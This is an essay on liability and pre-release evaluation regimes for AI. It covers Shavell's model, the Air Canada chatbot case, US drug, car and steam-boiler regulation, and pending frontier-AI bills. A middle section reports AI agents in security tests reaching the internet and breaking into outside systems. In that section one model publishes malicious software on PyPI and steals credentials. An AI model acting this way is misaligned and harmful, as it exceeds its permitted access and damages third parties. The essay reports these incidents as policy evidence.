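# Building liability and evaluation institutions for AI systems

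## What liability and evaluation regimes do, and why AI is hard for them

Societies control dangerous products and activities in two main ways. They set conditions that a maker must meet before anyone is harmed, such as a written standard, a test or a permit. They also make whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards, which compensates the victim and gives others a reason to take care. Lawyers call these *ex ante* and *ex post* control, from the Latin for before and after the event. Many risky activities are subject to both. Drivers, for example, have to pass a test and also have to pay for damage they cause.

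Governments, courts and companies are now trying to apply both liability and evaluation to artificial intelligence (AI). The same AI model can answer an airline's customers and break into a computer network, and the company that trained it may not have planned for either use.

### The basic terms

Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm. Under *negligence*, the usual rule, people pay only if they failed to take reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) recounts a 1932 US ruling that a tugboat without a working radio receiver fell short of reasonable care, although most tugs had none, because a receiver cost little compared with the lost cargo. Under *strict liability*, care is no defence, so a firm that blasts rock with explosives pays for a neighbour's cracked wall however carefully it worked. The Harvard legal economist Steven Shavell notes in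 *Liability for Accidents* (2008) that the law reserves this rule mainly for especially dangerous activities. A court applying strict liability needs to establish the harm and its cause, while a court applying negligence must also work out how much care was reasonable and how much the injurer took. *Product liability* makes makers and sellers liable for harm from a defective product, such as a new ladder whose rung snaps under someone's weight.

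Five terms describe checks made before harm occurs. An *evaluation* tests what an AI model can do or tends to do, much as a crash test does for a car. An *audit* is an outside check of whether a developer's claims are true and its safety practices adequate, like an independent accountant's review of a company's books. *Certification* is a recognised body's formal statement that a product or organisation meets a standard, such as a testing laboratory's safety mark on an electric kettle. *Accreditation* is a national body's confirmation that a certifier, such as the kettle laboratory, is competent and independent. *Licensing* forbids a product or activity until a public authority approves it, which is how most countries treat new medicines.

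### Shavell's four tests

Shavell's *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983, published in the *Journal of Legal Studies* in 1984) gives the standard answer to when a society should rely on payment after harm and when on rules before it. The choice depends on four factors: whether the private parties or the public authority knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay for the harm in full, whether the injurer would face a suit at all, and what each system costs to run.

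A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), illustrates the reasoning with everyday cases. If someone chops down a tree in the backyard and it hits the neighbour's garage, liability works well, because no agency could know the odds for that particular tree, the person responsible is obvious, and people can pay for damage of that size. Regulation suits milk better, because safe pasteurisation is easy to write down as a rule. It also suits asbestos better, because the damage can exceed the assets of the firms responsible and a patient may never learn whether a lung cancer came from the workplace, medical X-rays or natural causes.

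The model puts this in a few symbols. A firm spends *x* on care, the probability of an accident *p(x)* falls as *x* rises, and an accident does harm *h*. Society wants the smallest total of care and expected harm, *x + p(x)h*. A firm that always pays in full wants exactly the same thing. But suppose the firm has assets *y*, and a victim sues only with probability *q*. Then the firm minimises

*x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)*

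and takes too little care. A firm with $50 million in assets and an even chance of escaping suit would treat a $1 billion disaster as if it were a $25 million one.

Regulation avoids that problem, but the regulator knows only the average *h*, not each firm's, so it sets one standard for all of them. Firms that pose less risk than average then spend too much on care, and firms that pose more spend too little.

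In Shavell's example, potential harms are spread evenly from $10,000 to $100,000, and each extra dollar of care cuts the chance of an accident by about a tenth. The best single regulatory standard requires $86.12 of care. Liability alone does better than this standard when firms have $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued, or $70,000 and a 65% chance. The standard does better when they have $60,000 and a 50% chance.

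Using both liability and a standard is often better than using either alone. In the $80,000 case, the best standard drops to $70, because the prospect of a lawsuit already leads all but the least dangerous firms to spend more than that. In the $60,000 case, liability adds nothing, because without the standard even the most dangerous firms would spend only about $80, which is less than the standard requires. They should spend about $92.

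These figures are hypothetical. Shavell also extends the model to a hazard that the regulator understands and the firms do not. If firms underestimate the hazard badly enough, regulation works better than liability, even when the firms could pay damages and would be sued.

Shavell's model leaves out administrative costs, though he thinks they tend to favour liability, because courts act only after harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid whether or not it does. But claims are expensive once they begin, and Shavell cites estimates of a dollar or more in administrative costs for every dollar that reaches a victim. Similarly, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that victims receive roughly half of the money awarded in US injury litigation, compared with an estimated 85% in the federal scheme that compensates people for vaccine injuries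 without a lawsuit.

### A wrong refund promise

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Another page on the site said that the rate could not be claimed after travel, and the airline refused to pay. British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims, decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). The airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot told customers. The tribunal found that the chatbot was part of the website, that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to keep it accurate, and that the airline owed Moffatt C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages.

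Nearly everything in this case favours liability. Air Canada knew its own fare rules and could have checked the chatbot's answers against them, whereas an inspector would have to learn the refund policy of every business with a website. The airline could obviously pay damages. Moffatt needed no lawyer and had a screenshot as evidence. The tribunal decided the case without an oral hearing and ordered Air Canada to refund the C$125 Moffatt had paid in fees.

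Liability works less well here because many customers may never sue. The decision came fifteen months after the flights, and many people would have written off C$650 long before then. If only one misled customer in twenty pursues a claim, the company pays for only a twentieth of the harm it causes. Shavell's remedy is to multiply damages by 1/*q*, where *q* is the chance of suit, so here by twenty. Another remedy is a consumer-protection agency that can act for all the customers at once. This needs no new AI law. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, records a joint statement by the Federal Trade Commission and three other federal bodies that their existing powers cover automated systems. For this kind of harm, it therefore makes sense to rely first on liability, with a general consumer regulator as backup, and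 not to require approval for chatbots.

### A cyberattack by an AI agent

An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human direction. In July 2026, agents built on models from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, were undergoing a security test in a sealed environment. According to a timeline by the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), the models found a flaw on July 9 that let them reach the open internet, and two days later they broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16, said it involved about 17,000 actions, and suspected an AI agent. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the company did not learn whose agent it was until the following week.

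That disclosure led Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had ended in unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The earliest cases dated from April. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but they did have it because of a misconfiguration that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner, Irregular, had noticed.

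Anthropic held the records relevant to this risk, and no public agency did, but Anthropic did not examine them until another company's accident gave it a reason to. An agency that collected reports of such accidents from every developer would have the kind of shared knowledge that favours regulation in Shavell's extended model, though it would still know less than Anthropic about how Anthropic sets up its tests.

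Lawsuits are an unreliable deterrent here, because victims must first know they have been harmed. The two organisations that Anthropic reached had not detected the intrusions. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) describes a broader worry among legal scholars that AI harms, like harms to privacy and public health, can stay latent. Victims who know about the harm may still choose not to sue. Hugging Face's head, Clement Delangue, wanted companies held accountable but ruled out legal action for the time being, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026). By the end of September, however, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks, as Kovacs reported in *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (2026). Criminal cases look much harder. Legal experts told Tucker, for *Autonomous AI hacks raise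 thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026), that prosecutors would face an extremely high burden without evidence that anyone designed the models to hack outsiders.

The harm that Anthropic disclosed was small. In the most serious case, its model took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. Large developers can pay for harm of that size, but they might not be able to pay for an attack that disabled a hospital network or a power grid. The possibility of such an attack is the reason for requiring checks in advance.

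Cost also favors evaluation over litigation when the possible harm is large. Reading 141,006 test runs to find six bad ones would be absurdly expensive for policing refund promises, but it is cheap compared with the damage from a major cyberattack. Litigation would not be cheap. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), on AI systems that give legal help, argues that proving fault in an opaque system takes so much expertise and document disclosure that individual claims are often too expensive to bring.

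For this harm, then, rules on containment and monitoring should come first, with liability added for damage that developers can afford to pay for. Some would object to adding liability. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* argues that injury law handles ordinary harms reasonably well but is weakest at governing the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. It opposes proposals that would make developers pay when customers misuse a model against third parties.

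Wentworth's *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)* (2023) defends this kind of liability. Wentworth argues that with enough users some misuse is certain, and that only the maker can design against it. Useful products can also stay on the market under such liability, since a railway that pays for crops burned by its sparks can keep running if the trains are worth more than the crops. One commenter replied that malicious users adapt to whatever the maker does and can cause practically unbounded damage, so a single event could bankrupt a company whose products do more good than harm.

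That objection is a good one when outsiders use a model as a weapon, but it is weak for the July incidents, in which the developers were running their own tests and were plainly best placed to prevent the harm.

### Features of AI that strain inherited rules

Older regimes usually regulate a thing with a known purpose. A general-purpose model has many uses, with different levels of risk. In Shavell's terms, *h* varies enormously from one use to the next, so any uniform standard will be too strict for most uses and too lax for a few. As Kierans and colleagues explain, the European Union's AI Act deals with this by regulating on two tracks. It classes some systems as high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants. It also places duties on the developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", and presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took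 more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetical operations. Computing power is easy to measure, but it is only a rough guide to what a model can do and doesn't indicate where people will use it.

Responsibility is also split among the *developer* who trains the model, the *deployer* who uses it in a product or in its own work, and the user who gives it instructions. Each sees a different part of the risk. In comments to NTIA, Anthropic warned that holding developers solely responsible for all potential harms could hinder progress. Salesforce, which sells customisable AI tools to businesses, wrote that the customer decides how to use the tools and is the one who knows the risk to the people affected. Both positions suit the companies that took them, but both contain some truth, since a developer can't see a deployer's customers and the deployer can't see how the model was trained.

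AI models change fast enough to make test results outdated. Anthropic ran its first cybersecurity evaluations in February 2025 on 40 challenges, and by 2026 it was also measuring whether its models could find previously unknown vulnerabilities. The incidents it disclosed involved three models, which reacted differently to signs that their targets were real. Claude Opus 4.7 continued, Claude Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic cautions that three uncontrolled cases prove little about a trend, but they are enough to show that a certificate for one model should not pass automatically to its successor. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) concludes from such changes, and from harms that appear only in real use, that predictions made before release will always miss some harms and that rules for dealing with harm after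 it occurs deserve more attention than they get.

Liability is also hard to assign when a model does something nobody specified. Mythos 5 was asked to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional company's network. To reach it, the model decided to publish malicious software on PyPI, the public registry from which programmers download Python code. It needed an email address to open an account, and getting one seemed to require a phone number. The model tried and failed to raise money for a number, then found an email provider that did not ask for one. The software stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company whose credentials the model then stole and used. No person had told it to do any of this, and its instructions set no limits on where it could look. Someone hurt by a defective ladder can point to the faulty rung, but a claim over this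 incident would depend on what the developer ought to have foreseen. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, gave Tucker the comparison of an owner who leaves a tiger's cage unlocked, and who did not intend what the tiger did but knew it could happen.

Developers hold most of the evidence on that question, which complicates the first of Shavell's tests. Private knowledge normally favours liability, because the party that understands the risk can choose the right level of care. But victims need some of that knowledge to bring a case, and courts need it to decide one. NTIA observes that people harmed by an AI system may not be able to prove its role, or even recognise it. The more a developer knows that others don't, the less likely it is to be sued, and the weaker its reason to act on what it knows. Outsiders can narrow this gap only with access, which so far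 has depended largely on developers' consent. After the July incidents, Anthropic signed an agreement with METR, an independent evaluation organisation, for an investigation with wide access to records and staff. Anthropic says the agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended only if both sides agree.

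## Deciding whether to control AI before release, at release or after harm

METR could examine Anthropic's records after the July 2026 break-ins only because Anthropic agreed. A legislature that does not want to rely on such agreements has four main ways to step in, which differ mostly in what happens if the government does nothing.

Suppose a developer finishes a new model on March 1. Under a licensing law, the model stays inside the company until a public agency approves it. If the agency instead has 60 days to block the release, the developer can release the model on April 30 unless the agency has objected. Under self-certification, the developer declares that the model meets the government's safety standard and releases it the same day, but has to fix or withdraw it if the declaration is wrong. The lightest option lets the developer choose its own precautions, as long as it publishes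 them and keeps to them.

US drug law gave regulators a power to block new drugs in 1938 and replaced it with licensing in 1962, so it allows a fairly direct comparison of the two.

### Drug approval in the United States

In September 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee began shipping Elixir Sulfanilamide, a liquid form of an early antibacterial drug. Its chief chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a sweet-tasting poison. The company checked the product's flavour, appearance and smell, but not its toxicity, which no law required it to check. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had legal grounds to seize the stock only because the word "elixir" falsely implied that the product contained alcohol.

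The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 made companies submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The application took effect automatically after 60 days unless the FDA objected. In 1960, the company Richardson-Merrell applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, found the safety evidence poor and repeatedly declared the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period. She still had not approved it in late 1961, when doctors in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe limb defects in newborns. Thalidomide harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide.

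Kelsey kept thalidomide off the US market by extending a 60-day deadline that a busier or more trusting reviewer might have let run out. The drug still reached some American patients, because the 1938 law controlled sales and Richardson-Merrell had given doctors millions of tablets as experimental samples.

Congress dealt with both weaknesses in 1962. Since then, a company has needed the FDA's positive approval to sell a drug, and has had to show through controlled studies that the drug works, not just that it is safe. The FDA also gained control over the trials. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) describes how a company tests a molecule on animals, then checks for basic toxicity in people without the disease (Phase I), and then examines safety and effectiveness in patients (Phases II and III). The FDA bases its decision on the massive file of results the company submits. It often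 requires further trials after approval (Phase IV).

Carpenter and Ezell use the term *approval regulation* for compulsory tests combined with a veto that depends on the results. The tests and the veto strengthen each other. Companies run trials the way the FDA wants because they can't sell a drug without the results, and a company with other drugs in development has a reason to stay on good terms with the agency. The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that the FDA's influence over companies peaks just before a drug enters the market and drops sharply afterwards. The record of follow-up studies supports this. Carpenter and Ezell cite a count showing that companies promised 85 studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had fulfilled 26 of those promises five years later.

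A regulator with a veto can err by approving a harmful drug, as the FDA did with the painkiller Vioxx, which Merck withdrew in 2004 after five years on the market because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. It can also err by holding back a good one. The economist Sam Peltzman calculated in 1973 that the number of new drugs reaching Americans each year had fallen by more than half since the 1962 law, although the fall had begun earlier. Officials have more reason to fear approving a bad drug, because its victims can be identified, while nobody can tell which patients would have lived if a good drug had arrived a year sooner.

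### When a delay is worth its cost

An example with invented figures shows the trade-off between releasing a harmful AI model and delaying a useful one. Suppose a new model would give its users $1 billion a month more in benefits than their current one. It has a 2% chance of containing a flaw that would cause $100 billion in damage, and a three-month test would catch half of such flaws. On average, the test would prevent $1 billion in damage (2% × 50% × $100 billion), but the delay would cost users $3 billion in benefits, so the test would do more harm than good.

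If the flaw could do $500 billion in damage, the same test would prevent $5 billion in damage on average, which would justify the delay. The test would also be worthwhile at the original $100 billion if the agency could finish in three weeks, because the delay would then cost only about $0.7 billion. But a three-week test that caught only one flaw in ten would prevent $0.2 billion in damage, less than the delay would cost.

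Delay probably harms AI users less than it harms patients. Someone with an untreatable disease gets no benefit from a drug until it is released, while someone waiting for a new model can still use the old one. But a drug patent lasts for years and a frontier model may be out of date within months, so a three-month review could take up much of the model's commercial life. People who think some AI harms would be irreversible will want the review even if, on average, it would do slightly more harm than good.

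### How car makers certify themselves

The United States chose a different arrangement for cars. Under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966, the government writes safety standards and the maker certifies that each vehicle meets them. The government does not approve new models before they go on sale, although European countries require such approval. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration buys some cars from dealers and tests them.

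A carmaker that discovers a safety defect has to tell the agency, write to the owners and repair the cars for free. The agency can also investigate complaints and order a recall. This approach suits a product whose faults mostly show up one crash at a time, because the agency can act on the first reports before the total harm grows very large. Officials can also check whether a car meets the standards by measuring, for example, its stopping distance.

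Recalls depend on the maker admitting what it knows. In 2014 General Motors recalled about 2.6 million cars because the ignition switch could slip out of position, which shut off the engine and disabled the airbags. Some of the company's engineers had known about the defect for roughly a decade. A compensation fund later accepted claims for 124 deaths. The federal auto safety agency fined General Motors $35 million for reporting the defect late, which was the legal maximum at the time but trivial for a company of that size.

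Recall should in one respect work better for AI than for cars. Many owners never bring a recalled car in for repair, but a developer that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it for everyone within minutes. The developer loses that advantage if it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, because anyone can keep a copy. Even for a hosted model, recall may come too late, since the malicious software that Anthropic's model published reached real systems within about an hour.

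Self-certification also needs a standard to certify against. US federal law specifies how well a car must brake, but it sets no comparable requirement for frontier models.

### Models, applications or companies

Drug regulators deal with a molecule that stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy, and Carpenter and Ezell note that the FDA regulates the molecule even more than the firm. A general-purpose model is not stable in this way, and lawmakers have tried controlling the model, its applications and the company that builds it.

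AI Now argues for controlling applications. If a hospital wants software that looks for tumours in X-rays, testers can count how many tumours it misses. Nobody can list every harm the underlying model might do in every setting, and AI Now suspects that FDA-style testing of the model may be intractable. AI Now would still require documentation of the underlying model, because whoever tests the X-ray tool needs to know what data went into it.

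Deployers often can't do the testing because, as Carpenter and Ezell point out, they tend to have less expertise and money than developers and no access to the developers' private information. A flaw in one model can also turn up in a hospital tool, a tutoring app and a coding assistant, whose regulators may never share what they find with each other. In the July break-ins, there was no application to regulate because the developers were still running tests.

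Testing the model deals with the shared flaw once, and only a few developers have to comply. The law must then define which models it covers. The original FRONTIER Act, which members of the US House introduced in July 2026, covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). That is ten times the European Union's threshold. The count included later training if it substantially modified the model.

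Carpenter and Ezell describe how further training, or connecting a model to new software tools, can change what it does after approval. If each update needs fresh approval, the agency will get more applications than it can review. Exempting updates would mean that the model in use soon differs from the one the agency approved. Since 2022, US law has let the FDA approve a plan for future changes along with an AI medical device, and the maker can then make those changes without applying again. The same method could cover routine retraining of a frontier model, but it would not help with a new ability that the developer hadn't planned for.

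A check at release also comes too late to prevent harm from a model still inside the company. Carpenter and Ezell observe that a failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone, but a thief can steal and use an unreleased model. The July incidents showed another danger, because those models reached outsiders' systems without being stolen. In a September 2026 letter to the Senate, posted by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), a coalition asked for more examination of models before deployment "both internally and externally". Carpenter and Ezell go further and raise the possibility of requiring approval for large training runs. Congress's response to the thalidomide samples is a good precedent for acting this early, because it extended control from sales to trials.

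Regulating the company covers everything that happens before release, including its security, its experiments and its own use of its models. Bank regulation is the usual comparison. Carpenter and Ezell report that US regulators see hundreds if not thousands of indicators on each bank every quarter, and that government agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in May 2022. The Great American AI Act, a bipartisan House draft of June 2026, used a company threshold, which Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* gives as $500 million in revenue.

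Revenue is a poor measure of danger, though. Cheaper training methods may let a small company build a very capable model, and a rich company with excellent paperwork can still release a dangerous one. Supervision also fails when supervisors don't ask the right question. Carpenter and Ezell recount that regulators ran stress tests on financial institutions before the 2008 crisis but did not test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

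These weaknesses are reasons to divide the work of regulation. Existing consumer and professional regulators can handle applications such as Air Canada's chatbot, where the harm depends on how the system is used. Companies training frontier models need supervision as companies, because some of the worst risks arise before there is a product. Tests of particular models still matter, mainly as evidence for that supervision and for decisions about release.

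### Three federal bills and two state laws

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that by early December 2026 Congress had three serious proposals to regulate frontier AI. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law, but California and New York had already enacted disclosure laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

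| | Government power over release | Who examines the models | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Release requires approval | Independent verification organisations | Senate bill |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Secretary can block | Government evaluators inside companies | House discussion draft |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Government can block dangerous models | Independent verification organisations | House bill |
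| SB 53 and RAISE Act | None | Mainly the developers | SB 53 in force; RAISE from January 2027 |

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is closest to the drug law of 1962. It was introduced on December 3, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues regard it as a formal version of what the Trump administration was already doing. An earlier Senate bill also proposed licensing. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a proposal to bar advanced AI systems from commerce until they met safety criteria, under a programme run by the Department of Energy.

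The SAFE AI Act is stricter in several ways, even though it does not require a licence. Developers would have to meet government safety standards and would be liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before release, which would close the gap that the July incidents exposed. The other two bills leave testing to private verification organisations.

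The most unusual part of the SAFE AI Act would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, limit the pace of development. CAISI could make companies set and obey "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on the resources they use to build new models, such as computing power. It could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. Neither drug law nor car law has an equivalent, because drugs and cars don't help to invent more powerful successors.

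The draft's main weakness is its slow timetable. The Commerce Secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider a very long wait given how fast AI is advancing. In their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors also promise civil penalties and leave states free to adopt stronger rules.

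Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. It keeps a power to block launches, but without a standard to cite, a regulator has to argue each case from scratch. The value of such a power depends on what the government must show before using it. The Brussels Times' *Anthropic to put forward AI safety law* (2026) reports that Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October 2026 that would let the government block a launch if it found a risk of more than 50 deaths or injuries, or of more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the bill would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it already was.

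SB 53 requires much less. Large frontier developers in California must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a report whenever they release a new frontier model. They must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of risks from using models internally, so the law covers unreleased models. The state can fine a developer that breaks its own framework or misstates the risks, but it can't block a release on the grounds that the framework is too weak.

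New York's legislature went further in June 2025, when it passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have banned the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing the act that December, and the final law is much closer to California's disclosure approach.

Supporters of disclosure defend it as a way to learn. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe a dilemma in which acting early risks entrenching ineffective rules and acting late leaves people exposed. SB 53 addresses this by letting companies design their own precautions and collecting evidence about those precautions for later laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) likewise calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules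 can. The signatories of the letter to the Senate instead want the government to set the standards, because companies had not been fully open about losing control of unreleased models.

### Objections to licensing

Critics of licensing worry most about delay. AI Now quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who call an FDA for algorithms a recipe for "technological stagnation". The earlier arithmetic shows that they can be right, particularly if a slow review catches few flaws. Review speed depends partly on staffing. From 1992 the FDA charged drug companies fees, hired more reviewers and cut its approval times considerably. AI Now warns that, under this arrangement, the agency must regularly submit its budget to the companies it reviews. An AI regulator could avoid that with public money, but it would need a lot. The Great American AI Act draft would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI,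 according to the Institute for Law & AI, and embedding evaluators in every frontier developer could use that up quickly.

Licensing may also protect large companies from new competitors. AI Now notes that Microsoft lobbied for a licensing scheme, and says that the FDA's hurdles have reduced competition among drug makers. Supporters reply that licensing would cover only a handful of developers. Training a frontier model already costs so much that a licence adds little to the barrier, at least for anyone starting from scratch. But a badly drawn threshold could shut out small firms that modify existing models.

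By 2026, the large developers were mostly asking for lighter rules than licensing. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that OpenAI supported mandatory outside audits. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a frontier developer's blueprint that would copy state laws such as SB 53 into federal law and then override the states. Anthropic's draft set a high threshold for blocking a model. Weak rules are therefore at least as much of a concern as licences for anyone worried about companies shaping the law in their own favour.

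The objection about evidence is harder to answer. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and can estimate its probability from a trial. Carpenter and Ezell argue that some AI harms have no known probability, and that no one has yet thought of others. Testers who attack a model to find its weaknesses tend to try attacks they have already thought of. A model may also behave better during a test than in real use.

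AI Now replies that a licence helps to create the missing evidence. It cites the law professor Amy Kapczynski's point that people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. That is true, but controlled trials existed before the law required them. The best-known early randomised trial, of streptomycin for tuberculosis, appeared in 1948, and Congress did not demand controlled studies until 1962.

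For most of what a frontier model might do, AI regulators have no test as well established as the drug trials the FDA relies on. If every such model needed a licence, officials would have to decide largely on judgement, and like the FDA they would have an incentive to refuse when in doubt. Licensing is easier to justify for a few severe dangers that testers can already measure, such as the ability to break into well-defended computer networks. The possible damage from these is large enough to justify delaying a release. An agency could require a model to pass tests for these dangers before release, and rely on a power to block releases for the others.

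## Writing the standard that a system must meet

An agency that makes a model pass a test before release has to say what counts as a pass, and the kind of standard it writes limits what a tester can conclude. For an electric kettle, a *design standard* specifies how to build it, such as how thick the insulation on the wires must be. An inspector can measure that, but learns only that the maker followed the design. A *performance standard* sets a result, such as switching off before the casing melts if the kettle boils dry. Makers can reach that result however they like, and the tester learns what the kettle does under test conditions, which may differ from those in a kitchen. A *management process standard* covers the company, for example by requiring staff to log and investigate complaints. An auditor who finds good records can conclude that the company is organised to find faults, but not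 that the kettle is safe.

American steam boilers came under strict design and performance standards, though it took most of a century. The best-known AI standards in 2026 are process standards.

### Steam boilers on American rivers

A steam boiler heats water under pressure in a closed metal vessel. If the metal gives way, much of the water turns to steam at once and the boiler explodes. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that steamboat explosions killed about 3,270 people in the United States between 1816 and 1848.

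Most explosions happened at or near docks. Crews kept the fire burning during a stop to save time, but the pump that fed the boiler ran off the main drive shaft and stopped with the boat. The water level fell, and the fire weakened the exposed metal. Few people on the rivers understood this. A popular theory was that water in the boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen blew up. After an explosion near Memphis killed about 60 people in 1830, the Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers disproved the hydrogen theory in experiments that included blowing up boilers in a quarry, but their report reached few of the people who ran steamboats.

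Alabama began requiring steamboat inspections in 1826 and several states followed, but each law covered only travel within the state, as Invention and Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion* explains. After the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April 1838 and killed 151 people, Congress required a boiler inspection every six months but did not say what inspectors should look for. The law barred inspectors from having a stake in making engines or boilers, but their only pay was a $5 fee from the boat's owner. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent, and even an honest inspector could find little by eye. The law also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to pay.

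In 1852 Congress required the boilers of passenger steamboats to pass a pressure test every year. Government inspectors filled each boiler with water at one and a half times its working pressure, so a boiler meant to run at 100 pounds per square inch had to hold 150. Water hardly compresses, so a weak boiler usually leaks or cracks under this test instead of exploding. The law also capped working pressure at 110 pounds and set design rules, including a safety valve in a locked case and iron plates stamped with their quality. Inspectors could license engineers and pilots too.

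The annual figures that Langlois and colleagues give for the western rivers produce these averages, in which one person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile:

| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles |
|---|---|
| 1825–1829 | 44 |
| 1834–1838 | 23 |
| 1839–1843 | 10 |
| 1848–1852 | 8 |
| 1853–1857 | 2 |

The explosion rate halved after the 1838 law, but it had been falling for years, and Langlois and colleagues found no significant effect of that law. They did find a significant effect of the 1852 law. If the earlier trend had continued, explosions from 1853 to 1860 would have been nearly three times as frequent as they were.

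Even that result may overstate the law's effect. Better water gauges, and pumps that kept working while a boat was docked, spread just before 1852. The researchers also found a significant but weaker drop when they placed the break in their statistical model at 1854 or 1856. Histories such as *Gently Down the Stream* (2002) call both laws groundbreaking, which is fair because they began federal safety regulation. Langlois and colleagues think the government may have saved more lives by paying for research and spreading the results.

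A yearly test also can't detect problems that arise between tests. In 1865 the steamboat *Sultana*, badly overcrowded and running with a hastily patched boiler, exploded on the Mississippi. HSB's *The History of Hartford Steam Boiler* puts the deaths at over 1,800.

### Insurance inspections and the boiler code

The steamboat laws did not cover factories, whose owners often assumed that their boilers would explode sooner or later and kill one or two workers. In 1866 engineers and businessmen founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, now HSB, to sell inspections and insurance together. An insurer that has to pay for explosions has a reason to inspect carefully, and customers have to let its inspectors in to get the insurance.

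Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* carried an 1869 company report that only one of the 2,500 boilers in the company's care had been damaged that month, and only slightly. This is weak evidence that inspection prevented damage, because owners who bought inspections were probably more careful to begin with. HSB's *The Company* says the firm's "Hartford Standards" quickly became the specifications for boiler design. But owners could avoid inspection by going without insurance, and J.F. Ahern's *History of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers Boiler and Pressure Vessel* (2015) counts over 2,000 boiler explosions in the United States between 1880 and 1890.

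In March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killing 58 people and injuring 117. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a professional body, recounts in *140 Years and Counting* that the state then set up a five-man board, which published boiler rules in 1908. Other states began writing their own rules, so manufacturers might have to build the same boiler differently for each state. In 1911 ASME formed a committee to write a single code. The first edition came out in 1915 and, according to ASME, ran to 114 pages.

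Much of the code was design rules that an inspector could check by arithmetic. The highest pressure allowed in a boiler shell was

*P = (TS × t × E) / (R × FS)*

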